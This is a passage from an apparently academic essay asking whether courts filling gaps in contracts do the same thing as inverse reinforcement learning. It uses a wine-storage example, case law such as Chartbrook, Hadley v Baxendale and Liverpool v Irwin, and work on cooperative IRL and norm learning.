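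The equilibrium assumption plays the same role for several agents as the assumption of sensible choice does for one, but it is much less informative about a bargain. Suppose the collector names the most they will pay for a generator, the warehouse names the least it will accept, and there is a deal only if the collector's figure is at least as high as the warehouse's. If both name 80, neither can gain by changing their figure alone, because a lower offer or a higher demand would lose the deal. The same is true at 65 or 95. Every fee between the warehouse's cost and the collector's value is an equilibrium, so a program that observes 80 learns only that the cost was no more than 80 and the value no less.

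Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this difficulty arises generally. Because a game can have many equilibria, observing one of them is not enough to construct a meaningful reward function. They therefore studied games with an added term that guarantees a single equilibrium, but even in these games the agents' rewards cannot be identified without further assumptions.

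*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) relaxes the demand for perfect equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by changing only their own action, and looks for utilities that keep the total small. In simulated competition between firms, its estimates stayed accurate when the data were noisy or inconsistent, while an older method failed. This approach would help with parties who bargain clumsily, but it wouldn't separate the collector's preferences from the warehouse's power, because at a fee of 80 the total is already zero for any warehouse cost below 80 and any collector value above it.

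These methods work best when the observer knows the rules of the game. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes a large literature in which economists infer how much bidders value what they are bidding for, with a recent focus on online auctions. An auction has published rules, and each bidder takes part many times. The collector and the manager, by contrast, may have settled the storage fee in one conversation over lunch, with no set rules. Chiappori and colleagues note that researchers usually don't know how people bargained, so they use the Nash solution as a stand-in for the actual process.

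A program could try to learn the rules instead. *DIML* (2026) tries to infer the shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, rather than each agent's private reward in a fixed game. For a storage contract, both the mechanism and the private rewards would be unknown.

Like single-agent IRL, methods that recover a separate reward for each party have trouble with events outside the record. *MA-UITD* (2026) learns such rewards from fixed demonstrations, and its estimates for situations the agents never reached depend largely on the designer's modelling choices.

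The reply therefore answers the objection that IRL has room for only one agent. Version (b) can still hold with two hidden reward functions instead of one. But even a program that estimated both functions perfectly would need one of the rules in the table to turn them into a fee. Bargaining power is the easiest of these rules to treat as something to learn, because a party's usual share of the gain is a fact about how it bargains. A program that had seen many deals with known costs and values could estimate that share and predict the fee. Nash's equal split and the surplus rule, by contrast, are standards that somebody chose before looking at the data.

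### Which collector, and which warehouse?

All these calculations assume that the court knows whose preferences to use. Charny (1991), in *Hypothetical Bargains*, shows that the phrase "what the parties would have agreed to" leaves this open in two ways. The first is generality, or how far the court ignores the details of this deal and asks about deals of its type. The second is idealisation, or how far the court replaces real people with better-informed or more rational ones. A court can do either without the other, by imagining this particular collector with perfect information or ordinary collectors with their usual mistakes.

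Suppose this collector values a generator at 100, but only because they believe the grid fails twice as often as it does. With accurate figures, they would value it at 50. Other collectors value a generator at 58 on average, as in the earlier example where 40% were cautious, but they underestimate the risk and would value it at 70 on average if they knew the facts. The generator still costs 60.

| Whose preferences? | As they are | With accurate information |
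|---|---|---|
| This collector's | 100, so add the generator | 50, so leave it out |
| Typical collectors' | 58, so leave it out | 70, so add the generator |

On the same evidence, two of Charny's four readings favour the collector and two favour the warehouse. The "notional reasonable people" of *Marks and Spencer* belong in the bottom row, and at least some way to the right, because they are described as "reasonable".

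American judges have disagreed about the same choice. In *Pacific Gas* (1968), the Supreme Court of California had to decide how broadly to read a contractor's promise to cover "all loss" connected with its work. Justice Traynor wanted judges to consider all credible evidence of what these particular parties had meant, which puts his approach in the top left of the table. Twenty years later, in a dispute over whether a borrower could repay a loan early, Judge Kozinski attacked that approach. On Charny's reading, he wanted courts to give standard terms a standard meaning, the one that rational and well-informed businesses would want.

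IRL can reproduce part of this table. A program given the collector's mistaken beliefs can use them to interpret the collector's past choices and then plan with the correct probabilities, which moves it from the left column to the right without changing the underlying preferences. It can move from the top row to the bottom by learning from many collectors instead of one. So idealisation and generality do not in themselves separate courts from learning programs. But someone has to choose which cell the program should target. Charny traces that choice to the reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices or keeping the costs of making deals low.

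In *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract* (1992), the legal theorist Randy Barnett starts from what people in the parties' community commonly mean by silence. He would allow a court to presume that the parties meant whatever rational bargainers would have chosen, because most people are roughly rational and good evidence of their expectations is rare. He calls this presumption a halfway house. If a survey showed that collectors and warehouses expected something else, the court should follow the survey. In IRL terms, the rational bargain would be a prior that data can override.

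Burton doubts that such data will ever be adequate. He thinks most parties have no settled preference about how to fill a particular gap in isolation, because related clauses vary so much from one contract to another. Scholars who appeal to the majority therefore have to imagine what it would want. Burton would have courts ask which term the parties should have adopted to create a surplus, given the rest of their contract. The answer is a recommendation to the parties, and their preferences are only part of the evidence for it.

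Relying on what typical parties would want also hides disagreements among the actual parties. Craswell gives the example of a rule making all land sellers strictly liable for certain risks. The rule may be efficient overall, but owners of unusually risky plots would be worse off and have no reason to agree to it. Suppose that 60% of the collectors in a city are cautious and 40% thrifty, and that a court requires every warehouse to have a generator. If the warehouses raise their fees by 60, each cautious collector gains 40 and each thrifty one loses 30. The average gain is 12, so the rule passes the surplus test, but the thrifty collectors would still have refused the bargain that the court attributes to them. Compensation would have to come from the cautious collectors, and a court hearing a case between one collector and one warehouse cannot arrange that.

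## What changes when the parties know how the gap will be filled?

Contracting parties, or at least their lawyers, usually know something about how courts fill gaps. They can write letters for a judge to find, agree to keep some evidence out of court, or say nothing because they like the term the law will supply. The earlier sections left this out and had the court or program read the record of a deal as though nobody had written it with a reader in mind.

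### An email the judge may not read

In the wine case, the clause on temperature logs raised the probability that the collector was cautious to 73% and the expected surplus of a generator to +21. Suppose the warehouse now produces an email from the negotiations, in which the collector asked for the lowest possible fee and said that a warm day or two would do no harm. A cautious collector would send such an email with probability 0.1 and a thrifty one with probability 0.6. The probability that this collector is cautious becomes

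$$\frac{0.4\times0.8\times0.1}{0.4\times0.8\times0.1+0.6\times0.2\times0.6}=\frac{0.032}{0.104}\approx0.31$$

and the expected surplus of the generator falls to about −8. A judge who reads the email should leave the generator out, while a judge who may not read it should put the generator in.

In the United States, the parol evidence rule can keep such an email out of court. If the parties have put their whole agreement into a final document, neither can rely on earlier understandings, written or spoken, to add to it or contradict it. Many contracts have a merger clause stating that the document is the entire agreement. *Contract Interpretation Redux* (Schwartz and Scott, 2010) gives several reasons why parties might want the rule. They may have dropped a tentative agreement before signing, or a salesperson may have promised more than the company was willing to deliver. They may also have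 meant part of their understanding not to be legally enforceable.

States differ on how strictly to apply the rule. New York courts treat a merger clause as almost conclusive and presume that a document is complete if it looks complete. California courts will hear outside evidence that the parties did not intend the document to be complete, even if it contains a merger clause. Scott counted 38 states that side with New York on the broader question of how much evidence to admit, and nine that side with California. Courts are less consistent about outside evidence in disputes over implied terms, but most of the reasons for excluding it apply there too.

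English courts have their own rule against using negotiations to interpret a contract. In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a badly drafted price formula. Persimmon had built flats on Chartbrook's land in London and owed it an extra payment if they sold well. On Chartbrook's reading of the formula this came to £4,484,862, and on Persimmon's to £897,051. A judge in the court below had thought the negotiations confirmed Persimmon's reading. The Lords also decided for Persimmon, but relied on the document and its commercial purpose and refused to consider the negotiations.

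Lord Hoffmann accepted that negotiations can sometimes show what the parties meant. But he thought they usually don't help, because each side's position changes from letter to letter and only the final document records an agreement. If courts considered the negotiations, lawyers would have to read all the correspondence in every dispute, and the results would be harder to predict. A bank that had lent money on the security of the contract would not have seen the letters. He also worried that negotiators would start writing letters to influence a judge. British courts had begun to consult some parliamentary statements when interpreting statutes, and this had encouraged ministers to make statements in the hope of influencing the courts.

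Standard IRL has no counterpart to this last worry, because it assumes that people act to get what they want and not to influence what the program infers. Suppose collectors learn that a judge will give them a generator at the old fee if the judge thinks they are cautious. Thrifty collectors then have as much reason as cautious ones to write about a fear of power cuts. If both types send the same emails, the judge can't use the emails to tell them apart. But nobody trying to win a generator would have asked for a low fee, so the collector's request for one is honest evidence. A rule that excludes all negotiations would discard it along with the planted evidence.

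Lord Hoffmann admitted that the rule may hold people to a contract that a reasonable observer of the negotiations would not have thought they intended, but he defended it "in the more general interest of economy and predictability". A party can still use the negotiations to prove that both sides knew a background fact, or that they habitually used a word in a private sense. If the document fails to record what the parties agreed, a court can correct it through a separate remedy called rectification.

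Some other legal systems do not have this exclusion. French law treats the parties' intentions as a fact about their minds, so anything they said or did may be relevant, and the United Nations convention on international sales also allows evidence of negotiations. A French judge therefore starts with a record much closer to the one that would suit an IRL program.

### What the parties did next

If filling gaps works like IRL, which learns from what people do, one might expect courts to be particularly interested in how the parties carried out their contract. Lord St Leonards described much the same kind of inference in *Attorney-General v Drummond* (1842), when he said that if someone told him what they had done under a deed, he would tell them what the deed meant.

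Modern English law rejects the slogan for contracts that are entirely in writing. In *L. Schuler A.G. and Wickman Machine Tool Sales Ltd* (1973), an agent selling a German company's presses had promised, as a "condition" of the contract, to visit certain car manufacturers every week. They disagreed about whether a single missed visit allowed the company to end the contract. The House of Lords held that the court could not use the parties' later conduct to decide what they had meant by "condition". Lord Reid had given the usual reason three years earlier, in *Whitworth Street Estates (Manchester) Ltd v James Miller and Partners Ltd*, which is that a contract could otherwise mean one thing on the day the parties signed it and another a year later. The same decision allows later conduct as evidence that a contract exists, but not as evidence of its terms.

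If the collector and the manager had made their deal over lunch and written only part of it down, an English judge could consider how they behaved afterwards. In a speech about a 1999 employment case, Lord Neuberger recounted Lord Hoffmann's explanation of why oral agreements are treated differently. Judges used to decide points of law and juries points of fact. The meaning of a written contract became a point of law because many jurors could not read and standard contracts needed consistent interpretation. The meaning of an oral contract remained a point of fact, so a court can consider the parties' own understanding and later actions.

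American law is more receptive. Under section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a "course of performance" exists when a contract involves repeated occasions for performance and one side accepts what the other does without objection, knowing what it is and having a chance to object. Such conduct can help show what the agreement means and can supplement or qualify its terms. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* has a similar rule that extends beyond the transactions the Code covers.

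Suppose the power had failed briefly in each of the last three summers. Each time, the warehouse told the collector about the outage and waited for the power to return, and the collector went on paying and never complained. An American court could treat this as evidence that the warehouse had no duty to provide backup power. An IRL program would also lower its estimate of the collector's caution. This is the closest contract law comes to learning from behaviour, but the court and the program still weigh the evidence differently.

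The program would start revising its estimate after the first power cut, whereas the Code requires repeated occasions. If the sources of evidence conflict, the Code also gives priority to the express terms, then the course of performance, then the parties' conduct under earlier contracts, and finally the customs of the trade. Bayesian inference has no fixed ranking, so strong evidence of a custom could outweigh a few ambiguous incidents between the parties.

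Schwartz and Scott describe a builder who puts up a worse structure than the contract requires and then claims that the parties wanted it. If courts treated poor work as evidence that the parties had agreed to it, builders would have a reason to do poor work. A court should therefore not change its estimate of the contract because of the builder's conduct. The Code gives some protection against this tactic by requiring that the other side knew about the conduct and didn't object, but a customer may keep quiet merely to avoid a quarrel.

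Some businesses don't want courts to consider their later conduct. Schwartz and Scott quote a 2005 contract in which the juice company Cargill agreed to buy fruit. Under that contract, no course of dealing or course of performance can commit either party to duties that the document does not expressly state.

### When knowing less is worth it

Clauses like Cargill's suggest that courts may ignore useful evidence because the parties want them to. This explanation would help defend both the evidence rules and the claim that filling gaps is the same as learning preferences.

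Schwartz and Scott argue that most firms want courts to decide on limited evidence. More evidence makes a court more accurate, but somebody has to find it, present it and argue about it. A firm that cares only about its average profit will accept mistakes in individual cases if courts are right on average, and will not pay for a long trial just to make each result more reliable. Few business contracts are so important that one mistake could ruin the firm. Schwartz and Scott therefore think courts should normally decide on a narrow base of evidence, mainly the contract, the pleadings and what the parties did or failed to do. Firms that want a judge to see more can say so in the contract.

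In the wine example, a judge who hasn't searched the correspondence would add the generator, for an expected surplus of about 21. A search has a 24% chance of finding an email like the one above. Leaving the generator out in those cases would avoid an average loss of about 8, so the search is worth about 2 to the parties. If it costs more than that, they do better under a rule that excludes the emails, even though the rule sometimes produces the wrong term.

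Critics object that inaccurate courts encourage cheating. Schwartz and Scott reply with an example in which a structure worth 120 to the buyer costs 80 to build and sells for 100. The court interprets the contract correctly 55% of the time, requires too little of the builder 22.5% of the time, and requires too much the other 22.5%. A builder who complies earns 11 on average. A builder who spends 40 on an inferior structure, and who profits only when the court requires too little, loses 2 on average. The example assumes the court is right more often than not and errs equally in both directions. A court that consistently required too little would give builders much more reason to cheat.

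The evidence about what firms want is limited but supports the same conclusion. In a study of 2,865 contracts by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller, the parties chose New York law in 46% and California law in less than 8%, although only New York was a more common place of business for the parties. Miller attributes much of the gap to New York's stricter approach to contracts. Firms may also choose New York because their lawyers know its law or because their lenders insist on it, so we can't tell from the figures how many chose it for its evidence rules.

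If Schwartz and Scott are right, a court that refuses to read the email may still be following the parties' preferences. They observe that parties can share an intention about how a court should find out what they meant, as well as about the deal itself. A merger clause is good evidence of such an intention. A value-learning program could likewise respect the wishes of a user who wants good help but doesn't want the program to read their private messages.

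This supports the identity claim only for some exclusions. English courts apply their rule without asking whether the parties wanted it, partly to protect outsiders such as lenders. In California, a court may hear evidence even if two firms tried to exclude it. Schwartz and Scott complain that courts like California's override the parties' wishes. Their theory also covers only contracts between firms, so it does not establish what a private wine collector would want.

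Version (b) of the claim, that the two procedures share an inference step, still holds here. The judge can apply Bayes' theorem to whatever evidence the law admits, and a program given the same evidence would reach the same estimate. Version (a), that the whole procedures are the same, is harder to reconcile with a rule that excludes informative evidence for the sake of people who are not parties to the contract.

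### A term that nobody wanted

Courts sometimes supply a term because a party would dislike it. The legal economists Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such a term a penalty default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). It is meant to make the party who dislikes it negotiate a different term, and so reveal information to the other side or to the courts.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a flour mill in Gloucester had broken, and the owners hired a carrier to take it to an engineer as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, and the mill stood idle longer as a result. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, on its view of the facts, the carrier had no reason to know that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. A customer who risks unusually large losses must therefore mention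 them before making the contract, or bear them.

To see why this might be useful, suppose that 90% of collectors store ordinary wine worth 1,000 and 10% store rare wine worth 20,000, and the warehouse can't tell them apart. Each collection has a 1% chance of spoiling, and the warehouse can remove that risk by taking special care, which costs 50. Special care isn't worth it for ordinary wine, whose expected loss is 10, but it is for rare wine, whose expected loss is 200.

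If the warehouse must compensate everyone in full, its expected cost per collection is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200, or 29. Competition leads it to add 29 to everyone's fee. Owners of rare wine could reveal themselves and pay 50 for special care, but they are better off keeping quiet and paying 29, so the warehouse never learns which bottles need special care.

Now suppose the warehouse owes at most 1,000 unless the customer has warned it, and the warehouse adds only 10 to the ordinary fee. Staying silent costs an owner of rare wine 200, made up of that 10 and an uninsured expected loss of 190. Warning the warehouse costs 50, so the owner gives the warning and the warehouse takes special care of the right bottles. The gain comes from a rule that gives silent owners of rare wine worse terms than the bargain they would have made.

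In a dispute about spoiled wine, an IRL program would try to infer what the collection was worth to its owner. Under the rule in *Hadley*, a court could learn that it was worth 20,000 and that both sides would have agreed on special care for 50, and still award only 1,000. If the court based the award on the agreement they would have made, the next owner would have no reason to disclose the wine's value before signing a contract.

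Ayres and Gertner's example about quantities is even further from the hypothetical bargain. The Uniform Commercial Code lets courts supply a missing price, but a court generally cannot enforce a substantial sale if the written record leaves out the quantity. In effect, the law sets the missing quantity at zero, which hardly anyone who signs a sales contract would want. Ayres and Gertner explain that a court can look up a market price fairly cheaply, but stating the quantity in the contract costs the parties far less than it would cost a court to work it out later.

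Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the supposed examples of penalty defaults have other explanations. The rule in *Hadley* may simply suit most customers. In the wine example, 90% of collectors would choose the cap of 1,000, because it saves them from subsidising the owners of rare wine. A missing quantity may also suggest that the parties had not finished negotiating, in which case a court that refuses to enforce the sale is drawing an inference from evidence.

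A defender of the identity claim can add that a known penalty default makes silence informative. Once every owner of rare wine has a reason to speak, a silent customer is probably an ordinary one, and the cap gives that customer roughly what they want. This reply works for customers who know the rule, but an owner who has never heard of it will stay silent too. The court will then apply the cap even if evidence shows the silence was a mistake.

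### Teaching the machine

Standard IRL has no equivalent of a customer who speaks up, because it assumes that a program observes a person who isn't trying to teach it. That makes it a poor match for people who draft contracts with a future judge in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a better model, in which the person knows that the machine is learning and can choose to teach it.

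"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models preference learning as a game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on a number or list of numbers, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. In each round, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and then see what the other did. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by helping it learn.

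In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects the human to act this way, and starts with no view about θ, would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the first round is worth 1, but the robot concludes that the human likes both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gains about 4 in the second round after giving up 0.02 in the first.

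A good teacher behaves differently from an expert working alone. In simulations with 500 reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with ones designed to teach. The robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, whereas a teacher might visit two good areas so that the robot learned about both. Robots shown the teaching demonstrations performed better on every measure.

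Parties teach judges in much the same way. Schwartz and Scott imagine a chemical company that orders "a structure" of certain dimensions. If the contract opens with a recital that the company will store dangerous chemicals in the structure, a judge will know that a gazebo would be unsuitable. If the company does want a gazebo for the lawn outside its office, the recital can say so. Each extra detail costs something to write, so the parties stop when the next one would cost more than it adds to the expected value of the contract. The human in the game also accepts a small loss now for a better decision later.

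The parallel is limited because the human and the robot share a reward, while the parties to a contract do not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this contrast when they compare their game with economic models of employers and employees. An employee has their own aims, whereas the robot has none and fails only because it lacks information. They suggest that future work could study a robot that serves several humans with competing aims, which would be closer to a judge's position.

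When they sign, the collector and the warehouse both want a judge to understand any term that benefits them jointly. Even then, they have opposite interests in the fee, and the owner of rare wine may prefer to conceal its value. After the wine has spoiled, the collector wants the judge to find a duty to own a generator, whether or not anyone valued one when they signed, and the warehouse wants the judge to find no such duty. The judge therefore can't take either side's testimony at face value, as a robot in the cooperative game can take the human's lessons, because in that game neither player could gain by deceiving the other.

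Penalty defaults partly make up for the parties' lack of a common interest. In the game, the human teaches the robot because a better-informed robot gives the human more of what they want, whereas the owner of rare wine informs the warehouse because staying silent would cost the owner 200. That incentive is weaker if the warehouse has no competitors, because it could then raise its fee on hearing this by nearly as much as the owner stands to lose.

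### What silence means under a known rule

If both parties know the default rule and leave it alone, a court may not need to imagine a bargain. Barnett argued in another 1992 article that when parties know the default, their silence can itself be consent to it, so the court is enforcing a choice they made. The lawyers who don't mention sandbagging in their agreements because they trust Delaware's default have consented in this sense.

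When the parties know the rule for filling a gap, what we can infer from their silence depends on that rule. Suppose all collectors and warehouses know the law, and negotiating a clause about generators costs 15. As before, a generator creates a surplus of 40 if the collector is cautious and a loss of 30 if the collector is thrifty.

| Default rule | Who negotiates a different term? | Who stays silent? |
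|---|---|---|
| No generator | Cautious collectors, for a net gain of 25 | Thrifty collectors |
| Generator required | Thrifty collectors, for a net gain of 15 | Cautious collectors |

A collector who stays silent is thrifty under one rule and cautious under the other. A program that learned from silent contracts without knowing the default could not tell which type the collector was. A court that merely enforces the default reaches the right result in both cases without estimating anyone's type. If a special clause cost 50 to negotiate, neither type would negotiate one, so we could not infer the collector's type from silence under either rule.

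The argument from consent is weak when people don't know the law. Their ignorance is often sensible, since learning every default would take more effort than it is worth. Barnett therefore proposes choosing defaults that match what ordinary people would expect. A well-informed business that wants something else then has to say so, which alerts the customer. This resembles a penalty default aimed at the party who knows the law, but Barnett's main concern is whether the other party really consented.

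### Naming the model in the contract

Parties could know even more precisely how a court will fill the gaps in their contract if they chose the method themselves. Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, which would refer disputes about an omitted or ambiguous term, at least initially, to a named language model. The clause would also specify how to question the model and what other information it may use. They compare this to existing contracts that adopt an industry's standard definitions or name the dictionary that governs disputed words. They acknowledge, however, that courts might not accept a clause that selects a method of interpretation.

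The parties could also name several models, though the models' shared mistakes limit how much reliability that adds. The clause would then need a rule for ties. Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority of their six models, which left eight of the 119 contracts without an answer.

The biggest change would come before signing, when both sides could run the draft through the chosen model and see how it would fill each gap. The collector and the manager might ask about power cuts and learn that the model predicts no duty to own a generator. If they dislike the answer, they can write a different term. Arbel and Hoffman expect experienced parties to then leave far fewer gaps by accident.

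If both parties see the model's prediction and like it, they adopt it by staying silent, much as they might adopt a standard set of definitions. It then no longer matters whether the model correctly predicted what they would otherwise have agreed. The model has done something closer to offering them a term than to learning their preferences.

But one party may have disliked the prediction and kept quiet, because raising it would have started an argument that could have prevented the deal. Arbel and Hoffman think this silence is harder to treat as agreement. Some lawyers would say that even reluctant consent is enough, as it is when someone signs despite disliking a legal default. Others would turn to doctrines such as good faith or penalty defaults.

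Another difficulty is that parties who leave a gap because they relied on a model's prediction could get a different prediction after the model is updated. Arbel and Hoffman would read a clause that names a model without a version as including later versions, because courts often read references to industry standards that way. In the Florida divorce that Grimmelmann and colleagues examined, a later version of a model reversed the earlier one's answer. To avoid this, the parties would have to specify the version they tested and make sure that somebody can still run it when a dispute arises.

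A court would also have to find out why the parties stayed silent. Arbel and Hoffman suggest letting each side obtain evidence of which models the other used while drafting, what those models predicted, and whether anyone raised the point and then dropped it. Much of that evidence would come from the negotiations, so the parol evidence rule could keep it out.

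## Can fairness, policy and authority be treated as more preferences to learn?

Some rules for filling gaps do not start from what the parties wanted. One is section 204 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that a private body of lawyers publishes and courts often follow. According to Speidel, the rule applies when the parties' bargain is definite enough to be a contract but they "have not agreed with respect to a term which is essential" to their rights and duties. The court then supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances.

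Before applying section 204, a court must ask whether the parties meant to conclude a bargain and whether the evidence favours one side's understanding of the words. That evidence includes the parties' earlier dealings, how they have carried out the contract and the customs of their trade. By the time the section applies, the court has already examined most of the material an IRL program would use and found no agreement in it.

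Comment d of the section's official commentary leaves some room for the hypothetical bargain, because a judge deciding what is reasonable may count how likely the parties were to have used a particular term as one factor. But where there was no actual agreement, the court should apply community standards of fairness and policy instead of modelling how the parties might have bargained. Speidel's stricter reading gives the hypothetical bargain no role.

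In the wine case, the hypothetical bargain and the community's standard of fairness could lead to the same term. Suppose people in the storage trade think it unfair to sell cold storage without mentioning that the cold depends on an unreliable grid. A duty to warn would satisfy that standard, and it was also the better term for the parties in the earlier calculation when there was no clause on temperature logs. But if the evidence showed that this collector would have given up the warning for a slightly lower fee, the hypothetical bargain would no longer include it, while the community's standard of fairness would still require it.

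Other bodies of rules combine the parties' wishes with fairness in different ways. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, list four factors for choosing a missing term: the parties' intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and fair dealing, and reasonableness (reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*). A commentary on a similar rule, Trans-Lex's *Supplying an ommitted term*, puts the parties' will first and allows the other factors only if that will cannot be established with enough certainty. Fairness could therefore outweigh reasonably good evidence of what the parties wanted under the UNIDROIT list, but not under the Trans-Lex commentary's approach.

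### Dark stairs in Liverpool

English courts also supply terms for a whole class of contracts, as the dissenters in Mr Barton's case would have done. The leading example concerns a council tower block of about 70 homes. According to isurv's *Liverpool City Council v Irwin*, a case summary for surveyors, the lifts kept failing, the stairs lacked proper lighting and the rubbish chutes were blocked. Mr and Mrs Irwin and other tenants stopped paying rent in protest. When the council went to court to evict the Irwins, they claimed in return that it had broken its own obligations.

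The tenancy document in *Liverpool City Council v Irwin* listed what tenants must and must not do, but none of the council's own obligations. A majority of the Court of Appeal refused to add a duty to maintain the lifts and stairs because, according to a digest of the case, a term must be both reasonable and necessary to make the contract work. In 1976 the House of Lords held that the council did have a duty to take reasonable care of the shared parts of the building, but found that it had done so.

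Lord Cross, one of the judges, said that when a court adds a term to all contracts of a certain type, it asks whether the term would generally be reasonable in such contracts. To add a term to one particular contract, the judge must also be able to say that both parties would have agreed to it without hesitation. The Liverpool tenants could hardly have passed the second test, because the one-sided document the council had written was, if anything, evidence that the council did not want a duty of repair.

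Someone who thinks that filling gaps is the same as learning preferences might explain the decision as an estimate of what typical landlords and tenants want. A flat high in a tower is worth little if nobody can safely reach it, so most landlords and tenants would want someone to maintain the stairs. This plausibly explains why the term makes sense, but it describes what the judges did less well, since they considered what this type of tenancy requires and took no evidence on what landlords and tenants generally prefer.

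Later courts need even less information about preferences. The Estates Gazette reported an appeal by another council whose tenancy agreement placed no obligations on the landlord. A landlord usually has no implied duty to repair land over which a tenant has only a right of way, but the court applied the exception from the Liverpool case and dismissed the appeal. The tenant was entitled to damages and an injunction. The reasoning depended on the type of tenancy and the earlier decisions, so the court could have reached the same result without knowing what this council and this tenant wanted.

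### Terms that nobody can refuse

The parties can usually exclude a term implied by law if they say so clearly, but they cannot exclude a mandatory rule. Klass defines a mandatory rule as one that fixes the legal position whatever the parties say or do. His examples include minimum wage laws, civil rights laws and the rule against contractual penalties.

In *Edwards v Kumarasamy* (2016), the UK Supreme Court dealt with a statute of this kind. Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 adds a duty to repair to short leases of homes, and the parties cannot contract out of it. If the lease doesn't mention roof repairs, the statute fills the gap. If the lease makes the tenant repair the roof, the statute overrides that clause. A tenant who is good at roofing cannot agree to do the repairs for a lower rent, even if both parties want that. The agreement would still be unenforceable if an IRL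 program had learned both parties' preferences perfectly.

A court that overrides a clause is not filling a gap, because the contract already had an answer. But mandatory rules also limit how a court can fill a real gap. Suppose an employment contract doesn't mention pay, and the evidence proves that both sides would have agreed to an hourly wage below the legal minimum. The hypothetical bargain is clear but illegal, so the court must choose a different wage.

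Some mandatory rules take account of what people want. Parliament may have thought that most tenants would insist on landlords doing repairs if they understood the risks, which is the kind of preference an idealised party would have. But a minimum wage also protects workers who compete with the person willing to accept less, and civil rights laws protect people whom both parties to a contract might prefer to exclude. Treating these rules as preference learning requires counting the preferences of people outside the contract.

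Klass makes a similar point about default rules. Lawmakers may choose a default because it steers people towards a socially desirable result or even, as with penalty defaults, because a party will dislike it. Rakoff (2016) argues that a just relation between what each side gives and what it gets matters a good deal in contract law as a whole, although much modern scholarship ignores this. If that is right, fairness affects many ordinary contract disputes as well as the few that fall under a mandatory rule.

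### What the box-carrier knows

The vase story, which gave the comparison with machine learning much of its appeal, also depends on rules from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the worker avoids the vase through common sense "about what actions society will sanction", that is, punish. The worker expects blame from others and may also feel guilty, because people learn to apply other people's judgments to themselves.

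Contracts with exactly the same wording can have different implied terms in different circumstances. The worker might be unable to move the boxes in time without knocking over the vase. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in a place where nobody cares about vases. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover.

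Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can work out the norms of whatever community they are in, and that count an action as worse if they predict the community would judge it wrong. They conclude that designers cannot solve the problem by telling a robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible, or by programming in one community's values.

They regard this as a separate research programme because norms belong to groups and preferences to individuals. They add that norms also shape preferences. If the worker prefers the longer route only because she expects blame for breaking the vase, her preference results from the norm and so cannot explain it.

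An example shows why the difference matters for IRL. Suppose walking around the vase takes a worker 1 unit of effort. One worker loves vases and would feel a loss of 20 if this one broke. Another doesn't care about vases but expects to lose 20 in pay if it breaks. Both walk around it every time, so no record from this workplace can distinguish them. If they move to a company that never charges for breakages or blames anyone for them, the first worker will still walk around the vase and the second will go straight through. A program that had modeled the norm as a personal taste would wrongly predict that the second worker would keep walking around it.

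But the example doesn't prove that learning norms requires a different method. A designer could add expected blame to the model as a separate feature and observe workers in several companies, much as IRL researchers use several environments to resolve other ambiguities. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a full account of norms would build on individuals' perceptions and valuations, although they deny that norms reduce to preferences. Their argument is therefore more convincing about what a machine has to learn than about the method it could use.

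The story is also about a worker, whereas the person who fills gaps in contracts is a judge. The worker needs to predict how her employer, her neighbours and possibly a court will react, which is plausibly a learning problem. If she can't tell, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that she and her employer can turn to lawyers and courts to settle the question. But a judge on the highest court can't settle it by predicting what that court will do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots would need their own institutions to resolve such doubts.

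Most later work still puts the machine in the worker's position. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which Gillian Hadfield co-wrote, extends the comparison with incomplete contracts to language models and looks to social, economic and contractual institutions for ways to guide them. Like the proposal by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, it concerns how a machine should behave under incomplete instructions and does not settle what a court does when it fills a gap in a contract.

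### Could a program learn the norms too?

An obvious answer is that fairness and policy leave traces in data, just as preferences do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would agree, since they want machines to learn norms. American lawyers held a similar view of their own work long before machine learning. Speidel recounts that in 1939 the legal scholar W. W. Cook wanted to sort reported decisions by their facts instead of by legal doctrine. Arthur Corbin, a leading contracts scholar, treated legal rules as tentative generalisations from a vast number of cases, and thought lawyers should keep testing those rules against the customs and opinions of the time. Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales, reportedly believed that the law of a transaction already exists in patterns of commercial conduct, and that a judge has to discover it there.

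One could even do this with IRL by treating judges as the experts whose behaviour the program observes. Suppose the program has a large collection of disputes about missing terms, with each possible term scored for how well it fits the parties' intentions and for how fair it is. The program then looks for the weights on these two scores that best explain which terms the judges chose.

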